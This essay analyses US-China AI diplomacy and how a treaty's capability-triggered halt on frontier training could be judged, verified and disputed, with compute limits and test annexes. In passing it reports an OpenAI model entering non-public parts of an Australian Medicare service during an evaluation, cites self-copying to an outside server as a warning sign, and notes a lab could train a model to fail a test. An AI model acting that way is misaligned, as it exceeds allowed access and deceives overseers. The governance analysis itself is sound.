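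US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the September talks, gave a little more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. In prepared remarks quoted by ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary included the alert channel but, as EconoTimes notes, did not list checks on models before release.

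Bessent spoke of either government notifying the other of a serious incident involving its own models. On that description, the government whose model caused the incident decides whether it was serious. The other government can complain about a missing alert only if it learns of the incident some other way.

An incident in June 2026 shows how much the missing definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of the incident until September.

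If the service had been Chinese, US officials applying the original American proposal would have asked whether the intrusion could threaten national security, and could reasonably have concluded that breaking into a statistics service did not. Under Bessent's later wording, they would have asked only whether the intrusion was serious, and uninvited entry into a foreign government's computers probably is. Under the published texts, the intrusion would only have had to be an incident. The American government would also have had to learn of it from the company before it could tell anyone.

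In that case the United States would have had a good reason to send the alert anyway. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. A prompt message saying that nobody had ordered the intrusion would lower that risk for both countries.

The two states' interests diverge when the event happens inside a laboratory and nobody abroad has noticed. If a Chinese company found that an unreleased model could do most of its research unaided, Beijing would gain little by telling Washington, and might prompt the Americans to speed up. A halt condition depends on this sort of event. Letting the sending state judge when to notify may therefore work reasonably well for a crisis line but badly for a halt condition, even if the same officials run both.

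The Trump administration has shown no interest in an outside judge. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that the United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. These statements don't rule out a small technical panel with one narrow task, but an American negotiator who proposed one would have to explain how it differed from what Kratsios rejected.

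### Whether the November exchange took place

Both texts promised a "next" exchange around November, which suggests that the governments had already counted one. That was most likely the discussion of AI during the trade consultations before the summit, which Xinhua described in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese authorities, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date.

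Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

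It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders' conversation could count, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) referred to a "Shenzhen dialogue". The officials may also have met without announcing it. Neither text says who has to attend an exchange or what they must discuss, so either government could plausibly say that it had kept this promise, or that the other had not.

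The leaders' new understandings in Shenzhen were no more exact. Trump told NBC that both sides favored "at least minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance.

Bessent reported a more specific agreement on military AI the next day, and described it in three different ways in one interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An AI system that chose a target for a single drone with no human involved would break the first promise but probably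 not the other two. A general who approved a campaign plan and then left the software to run it would satisfy the third and arguably break the first.

The Chinese account of the meeting includes the general sentence about human control but none about military decisions. The two governments may well have agreed on more than either has published. But an officer in either army who wanted to know what the agreement allows would have to ask their own government, and would get its interpretation. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which could record a single version of the agreement.

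Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "our interests will not always coincide" and notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

### Proposals that go further

Some published proposals would commit states to much more. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a text on a verifiable pause. A halt raises two factual questions, whether the capability that triggers it has been reached and whether the other side has stopped. Verification would answer the second. Monitors on chips might show that B's data centres were no longer training anything, but they would show much less about whether B's best model had reached the triggering capability, because that depends on what the model can do and not on how many chips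 are busy. The parties could therefore still disagree about whether a pause should begin, even if they could verify it perfectly once it had.

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed that states agree on warning signs. Choosing the signs in advance would help because governments would argue about the wording before either knew whose model would show them. But somebody would still have to notice a sign and report it. Suppose the list included a model copying itself to an outside server without permission. The laboratory would see this first, then perhaps its own government, and the rival government might never see it. The list would define "dangerous", but each state would still decide for itself whether a sign had appeared, unless the states also agreed on who makes that decision.

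*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. The treaty's limits would depend on how much computation a training run uses, rather than on whether a model has reached a stated capability. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring.

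The upper limit is low. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ such operations a second at its peak. If 1,000 of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed, they would reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Companies at the frontier have many times that number of chips, so most of what they now call frontier training would stop on the day the treaty took effect.

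This removes the hardest determination in A and B's agreement, which is whether a model "can" do most AI research and whether restarting a stalled run is human help. The parties would instead count operations. The draft assigns the checking to a new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and verify how their owners use them. In Franck's terms, the limit is an "idiot rule", easy to apply but sometimes wrong.

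States must still use some judgment even here. A laboratory might use one model to write training data for another, and its government could argue that only the second model's computation counts. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, and no instrument can measure whether research does either. One country might treat a technique that halves the cost of running a model as ordinary engineering, while another treats it as forbidden research.

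The limit will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new development methods could make their agreement less effective. If researchers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the computation, a limit of 10²⁴ will allow what used to require 10²⁵, and somebody will have to lower it. The state whose companies found the better method would have the most to lose from a lower limit, and might be the only one that knew it was needed.

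The draft's larger difficulty is political. It depends on an international body with access to both countries' data centres, but the American government has just said that it will not accept anything resembling global governance of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### A company that judges its own threshold

Nobody can yet observe a state deciding whether an AI capability has triggered an obligation, but AI companies make similar decisions. Anthropic, for example, wrote a threshold into its safety policy for progress that AI itself has accelerated, and the company decides when it has met that threshold. Under the policy, either observing such a speed-up or expecting one is enough.

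In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered this acceleration. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in November and said it understated how much progress had sped up. METR had also examined internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

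Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. Whether METR's review influenced the decision is not public.

Without the word "expected", the policy would have covered only observed acceleration, and by Anthropic's own account of its current models the threshold would not have been met, even though METR had just reported a doubling. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a faster rate of improvement on certain tasks may not be what the policy measures. But outsiders have little evidence for checking whether Anthropic was right about its current models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published assessment, because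 it could help other developers go faster.

That reason is plausible, and a government would have it too. The best proof that B's model can do most AI research may be a record of how it did the research, which is what B would least want to give A. An evaluator who sees the record in confidence can partly solve this problem, as METR did. But A then has to trust the evaluator, and is unlikely to trust one that B chose and could refuse to invite back.

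The comparison with states is loose in other ways. Anthropic had no obligation to any particular party to keep its threshold. No rival company had promised to stop at the same moment, so no second party had a competing reading to defend. Anthropic can also change its policy without anyone else's consent, while neither A nor B could change a treaty alone.

Investors can also sue a company like Anthropic over a materially false statement in the documents for a share sale, and a regulator can investigate. A foreign ministry that denies that a trigger has occurred runs no comparable risk. Anthropic's commercial interest may even have favoured the announcement, since prospective investors could take rapid progress as good news. But B would have to stop training if it announced that its model had met the trigger.

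## How an AI halt condition works when each state applies it

Suppose that this time A leads in AI and has the model closest to the trigger. The laboratory reports that the model can finish about half of the 100 research tasks without help. A score of 50 obliges both states to halt frontier training, but no neutral body will decide whether the model has reached it, so A and B must each decide for themselves. They have very different evidence and hope for opposite answers.

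### What B cannot see

State A's officials can order another test, but State B has to rely on its own intelligence services and what the company publishes. A could send B its results, but according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), reporting by developers does not replace outside verification.

B can learn little from even an honest score unless it knows how A's testers got it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, makes this point about elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other means that testers use to get a model's best performance. Without those details, a claim about what a model can do only describes a test set-up. The audit cites work by METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic, in which better elicitation changed results on some tasks much more than a newer model did.

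UK AI Security Institute researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured part of this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six models use far more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. Raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million increased scores on a set of expert-level mathematics problems by about 12 points on average. A larger budget increase also added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. The gains varied widely between models, and scores on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark hardly changed.

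A's testers could use the customary budget and report in good faith that A's model scores 44, while B's analysts assume a large budget and estimate 56. This twelve-point gap may widen, because newer models usually get more out of large budgets.

A and B could also disagree about whether feedback counts as "human help". In the same experiments, McFadyen and colleagues let the models answer repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra attempts added 9 points when a model got no feedback, and 25 when it was told after each attempt whether it was right. A could call that feedback help, since somebody had to supply the correct answers, while B could call it ordinary equipment, like a program that checks whether code runs.

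Developers' own policies are not much clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50 per cent on this point because its policy listed elicitation methods but did not show that they matched the efforts a malicious user might make.

The right answer can also change later. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would cap training computation, note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. Suppose researchers find such a method in September, and with it a model that A finished in March passes 50. B could argue that the model "could" do the work all along, so both states should have stopped in March. A would reply that a model can do only what somebody knows how to make it do. The plain "if" in the clause fits either reading.

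A state that halts also risks losing its lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If A had a lead of that size and halted while B secretly kept training, A could lose it in about seven months.

B's interest in a halt is less obvious, because a halt would keep it in second place. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. But an AI system that can do most AI research might let A extend its lead much faster, and B may then prefer a halt. The model below assumes that it does.

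### Two honest governments and a score of 50

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, A's model has a true score of 50. Each government measures the score independently, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 points, so about two thirds of measurements fall between 45 and 55. Neither government lies about its result, but A wants to be sure before it gives up its lead, so it declares that the trigger has occurred only if it measures at least 55. B wants to be safe, so it declares if it measures at least 45.

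A needs a measurement at least one standard deviation above the truth, which happens 16 per cent of the time. B needs one no more than a standard deviation below it, which happens 84 per cent of the time. They disagree when exactly one of them declares:

(0.16 × 0.16) + (0.84 × 0.84) = 0.73.

If both used 50 as their standard, measurement error alone would make them disagree half the time. Bias adds 23 percentage points and makes the disagreement one-sided. B calls for a halt and A refuses 71 per cent of the time, while the reverse happens less than 3 per cent of the time. After a few rounds, each would probably suspect the other of bad faith.

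If better tests cut the error to 1 point, A would declare only if its result were five standard deviations above the true score, a chance of about one in 3.5 million, while B would be practically certain to declare. They would disagree almost every time. Further from the threshold, more precise measurement does help. At a true score of 40, it cuts the rate of disagreement from 16 per cent to practically nothing. But between 45 and 55 the governments are applying different standards, and more precise measurement only makes that clearer. If A's models improve by two points a month, the dispute lasts five months.

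The assumed bias of one standard deviation on each side is large. In the experiments on interested readers, bias was about 14 per cent of random error for Canfil's lawyers and 76 per cent for the students with the accident file. Biases of those sizes would produce disagreement 51 and 65 per cent of the time, respectively. A government that stands to lose its lead in AI might be more biased than either group, but nobody has measured this.

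Sharing the data would do little by itself to prevent disagreement. If A and B used one joint measurement but kept their separate standards, they would disagree whenever it fell between 45 and 55, which would happen 68 per cent of the time. If they also agreed on 50 as the standard, they would never disagree.

Americans had a similar argument among themselves about whether Soviet nuclear tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting its yield estimates for the path the shock waves had taken, which lowered some of them from about 300 kilotons to within the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected to this correction and said the Soviets were probably cheating. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) argued that the claims of cheating were wrong because they did not properly allow for differences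 between the two countries' test sites. More readings from the same distant instruments would not have settled which correction to use.

### Who can start the halt

Under the plain "if", both states must stop once a model reaches 50, whatever either of them declares. In practice, someone has to announce that a model has reached 50, and the drafters could give that power to either state alone, both together, or the state whose company built the model. The table gives the chance that one round of testing starts a halt under each rule. For comparison, the last column gives the chance under an unbiased panel with the same measurement error and a standard of 50.

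| True score of A's model | Either state | Both together | Developer's state only | Unbiased panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50 | 87% | 13% | 16% | 50% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 84% | 84% | 98% |

If either state may declare, the halt almost never comes late, but false alarms are common and accumulate. With fresh, independent tests every month, an AI model that stayed at 40 would have an 88 per cent chance of setting off a halt within a year. In practice, errors would repeat from month to month, which lowers that figure. The calculation also assumes that B is as accurate as A, which is a favourable assumption for a government that has never had access to the AI model. If B's error were twice as large, its own chance of a false alarm at 40 would rise from 16 to 31 per cent in each round.

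B could also abuse this rule by timing its declaration. It might declare a week before A's largest training run finishes, or the day after its own finishes, when B would lose little by stopping.

Requiring both declarations hardly differs from leaving the decision to A, though it sounds fairer. Because A is the reluctant state, requiring B's agreement as well only lowers the chance of a halt from 16 to 13 per cent at a true score of 50. A could block a halt for months by testing on a small budget and asking for another review. If A sincerely wanted to stop but B expected to catch up by the summer, B could likewise withhold its declaration until then.

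If the developer's state decides whether the trigger has occurred, A has a reason not to test, since it cannot declare a score it has not measured. A could also time its declaration to its own advantage. It might finish its strongest model and then announce that the trigger has occurred, which would stop B's training while A kept running copies of that model.

The least bad arrangement is probably to let either state start a short pause but require more than one state's decision for a long halt. A false alarm then stops work for only weeks, and neither state can prevent a pause by refusing to look at the evidence. The parties still need some way to decide what follows the pause.

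### Counting computation instead

Many proposals avoid the capability question by limiting how much computation goes into training. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also treat computation as a stand-in. They suggest that states might ideally approve each system based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, but that the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that a threshold based on expected capabilities may be hard to enforce.

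A and B can also apply a compute limit earlier than a capability trigger, because they can calculate how many operations a run will use before it starts but usually cannot test a model's capabilities until it exists.

But B still has to find A's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly from its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or an office from above, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a government hides its chips, outsiders cannot rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them exists.

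Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of these limits, again assuming that each chip runs at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
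| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to police than one of 10²⁴, because breaking it takes either a site that is hard to hide or many years of work. A site too small for satellites to identify could break the 10²⁴ limit in a month. But the higher limit permits far more powerful models.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to come down to about 10²³ after two years to exclude the same models, and 100 chips in a container could reach the new limit in about a month. The draft's ban on research would slow this trend if it worked.

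Lowering the limit raises the same problem of who decides. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. Inspecting a suspected secret site also requires the Council's consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. If the Council cannot agree, the draft lets a state with "credible evidence" of a serious violation act against it, as a last resort by sabotage or military force, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The state would have to judge the evidence itself before acting. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only the technical side and leave open what should trigger a response and how the parties would settle disputes.

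### Writing the test into an annex

A and B could keep the capability trigger and define it by an agreed test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that others can check. For A and B, such a claim might read: "the model completes at least 50 of the 100 tasks in the annex, using up to ten million tokens on each, with the listed tools, no feedback on its answers and no more than one restart per task."

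This would end the argument about the fifteen restarts, and A could no longer demand 55. By the calculation above, a shared result and standard remove the disagreement completely if both states accept that the test was properly run.

The annex would have its own problems. Finke observes that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that withstands deliberate evasion. A laboratory could train its model to fail the test or, if it wanted a halt, to do unusually well. Keeping the tasks secret until test day would help, but someone other than A and B would then have to write and guard them.

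A fixed budget also becomes outdated. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score across a wide range of budgets, and the annex could specify that the best score in that range counts. Testing this way would be expensive, but far less so than a frontier training run. It would also raise scores, so A would probably ask for a higher threshold in return.

The states would have to write the test together as well. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong complains that American institutions set most of the standards for judging American models, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer assessed its own model. China would hardly accept an annex copied from an American company's safety policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability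 growth and prepare verification measures.

### Stopping during a dispute, and stopping for a fixed time

Without a special clause, A has no duty to suspend training while it argues with B, so A gains from a long argument. If a clause stops training by default, A loses from a long argument instead. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses such a default for monitored training runs, which may start only after American and Chinese inspectors have both approved them in writing.

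The default gives B a reason to drag out the dispute, so disputes need a short timetable. The same draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, but sets no deadline for the Council's decision, which A and B would need. They could also limit the harm from a mistaken complaint by applying the default only to new runs, so that A could finish the run in progress but not start the next. That is safe only if the current run is unlikely to produce something much more capable, and B may fear that it will.

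An expiry date is another way to reduce the loss from a mistake. If a halt ended after six months unless both states renewed it, A would lose less by stopping too early and might declare at 52 instead of 55. Its chance of declaring at a true score of 50 would rise from 16 to 34 per cent. A state that wants to resume can also wait for the halt to expire, without having to accuse the other of a breach.

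But joint renewal lets either state end the halt by refusing to renew it, even if the danger has grown. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse would use the remaining time to prepare. If the halt instead lasted until both states agreed to lift it, B could keep A bound indefinitely by refusing to agree.

Finke surveyed earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that would end once specified evidence showed its purpose had been achieved. For an AI agreement built on a compute limit, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree on any conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Five years is long enough to build such an organisation, but if A and B used the same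 term for a halt that one test can start, a false alarm could impose a five-year halt.

### A panel that only reports facts

A standing panel of engineers could run the annex test and publish the result without saying what the treaty requires. It might report that the model completed 52 tasks and that engineers restarted 15 runs. If the annex did not cover restarts, A and B would still have to decide whether a restart counted as help.

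Finke explains why governments might resist a council of experts with the broader task of judging the overall risk from AI. A state might disagree with the council about how to weigh unemployment against catastrophe, or about how cautious to be, and would see its rulings as a loss of sovereignty. Counting completed tasks raises neither problem. The *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a technical report on the 150-kiloton limit, treats deciding how to respond to a suspected violation as requiring both technical determinations and policy judgments. A fact-finding panel would take over only the technical determinations.

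In the illustration, an unbiased panel that measures no more precisely than the two governments gives a false alarm 2 per cent of the time at a true score of 40, and misses the trigger 2 per cent of the time at 60. A could still reject the panel's findings, but its lawyers would have to justify dismissing a published number. If B resumed training in response to a breach, it would also have a stronger case that this was a lawful countermeasure.

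The panel would need access to the model, which A may refuse. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by having its technical body test models at its own or monitored sites. Other states might receive a summary, but not the model itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of research on verification suggests that AI systems might one day run such evaluations without leaking sensitive data, but says that evaluating frontier models is still difficult. Inspectors who only watch for forbidden training have an easier job. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

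### The case for leaving the decision to each state

Governments make mistakes about each other, and a state that keeps its own judgment does not have to act on another government's mistakes. In August 1997 American officials alleged that Russia had carried out a small nuclear test. The allegation was false, and the Federation of American Scientists blames the CIA for much of it. If either state's declaration could halt AI training in both, a similar intelligence error in state B would also stop training at state A's laboratories, including any frontier training needed for work on medicines or defences against cyberattacks.

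Secrecy is a stronger reason. Scher and colleagues would require developers to give the technical body supervised access to all their training code and data for every monitored run, but they admit that verification risks leaking sensitive information. If B obtained the record of how A's model did its research, the agreement would have spread the capability it was meant to contain. Finke also expects states to be more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and ranks preserving sovereignty above verifiability.

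Discretion may also be tolerable if A is honest. With precise tests and a gain of two points a month, A would stop at 55 instead of 50, two and a half months late. The drafters could allow for this by setting the trigger at 45, so that A, still waiting for five extra points, halts at 50. But A might respond by waiting for a wider margin, and B, applying the same clause with its own bias, would start calling for a halt at 40.

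This example assumes steady monthly gains, but a laboratory may go from a model that scores 44 to a much larger one that scores 70. A would then declare the trigger met with a probability of 99.9 per cent, even by its own demanding standard, and B would agree. By then A would already have a model 20 points past the trigger, and a ban on further training would not stop A from using it. It would therefore matter little who applied the capability trigger. Only a limit that applies before training starts, such as a cap on computation, could have stopped the run.
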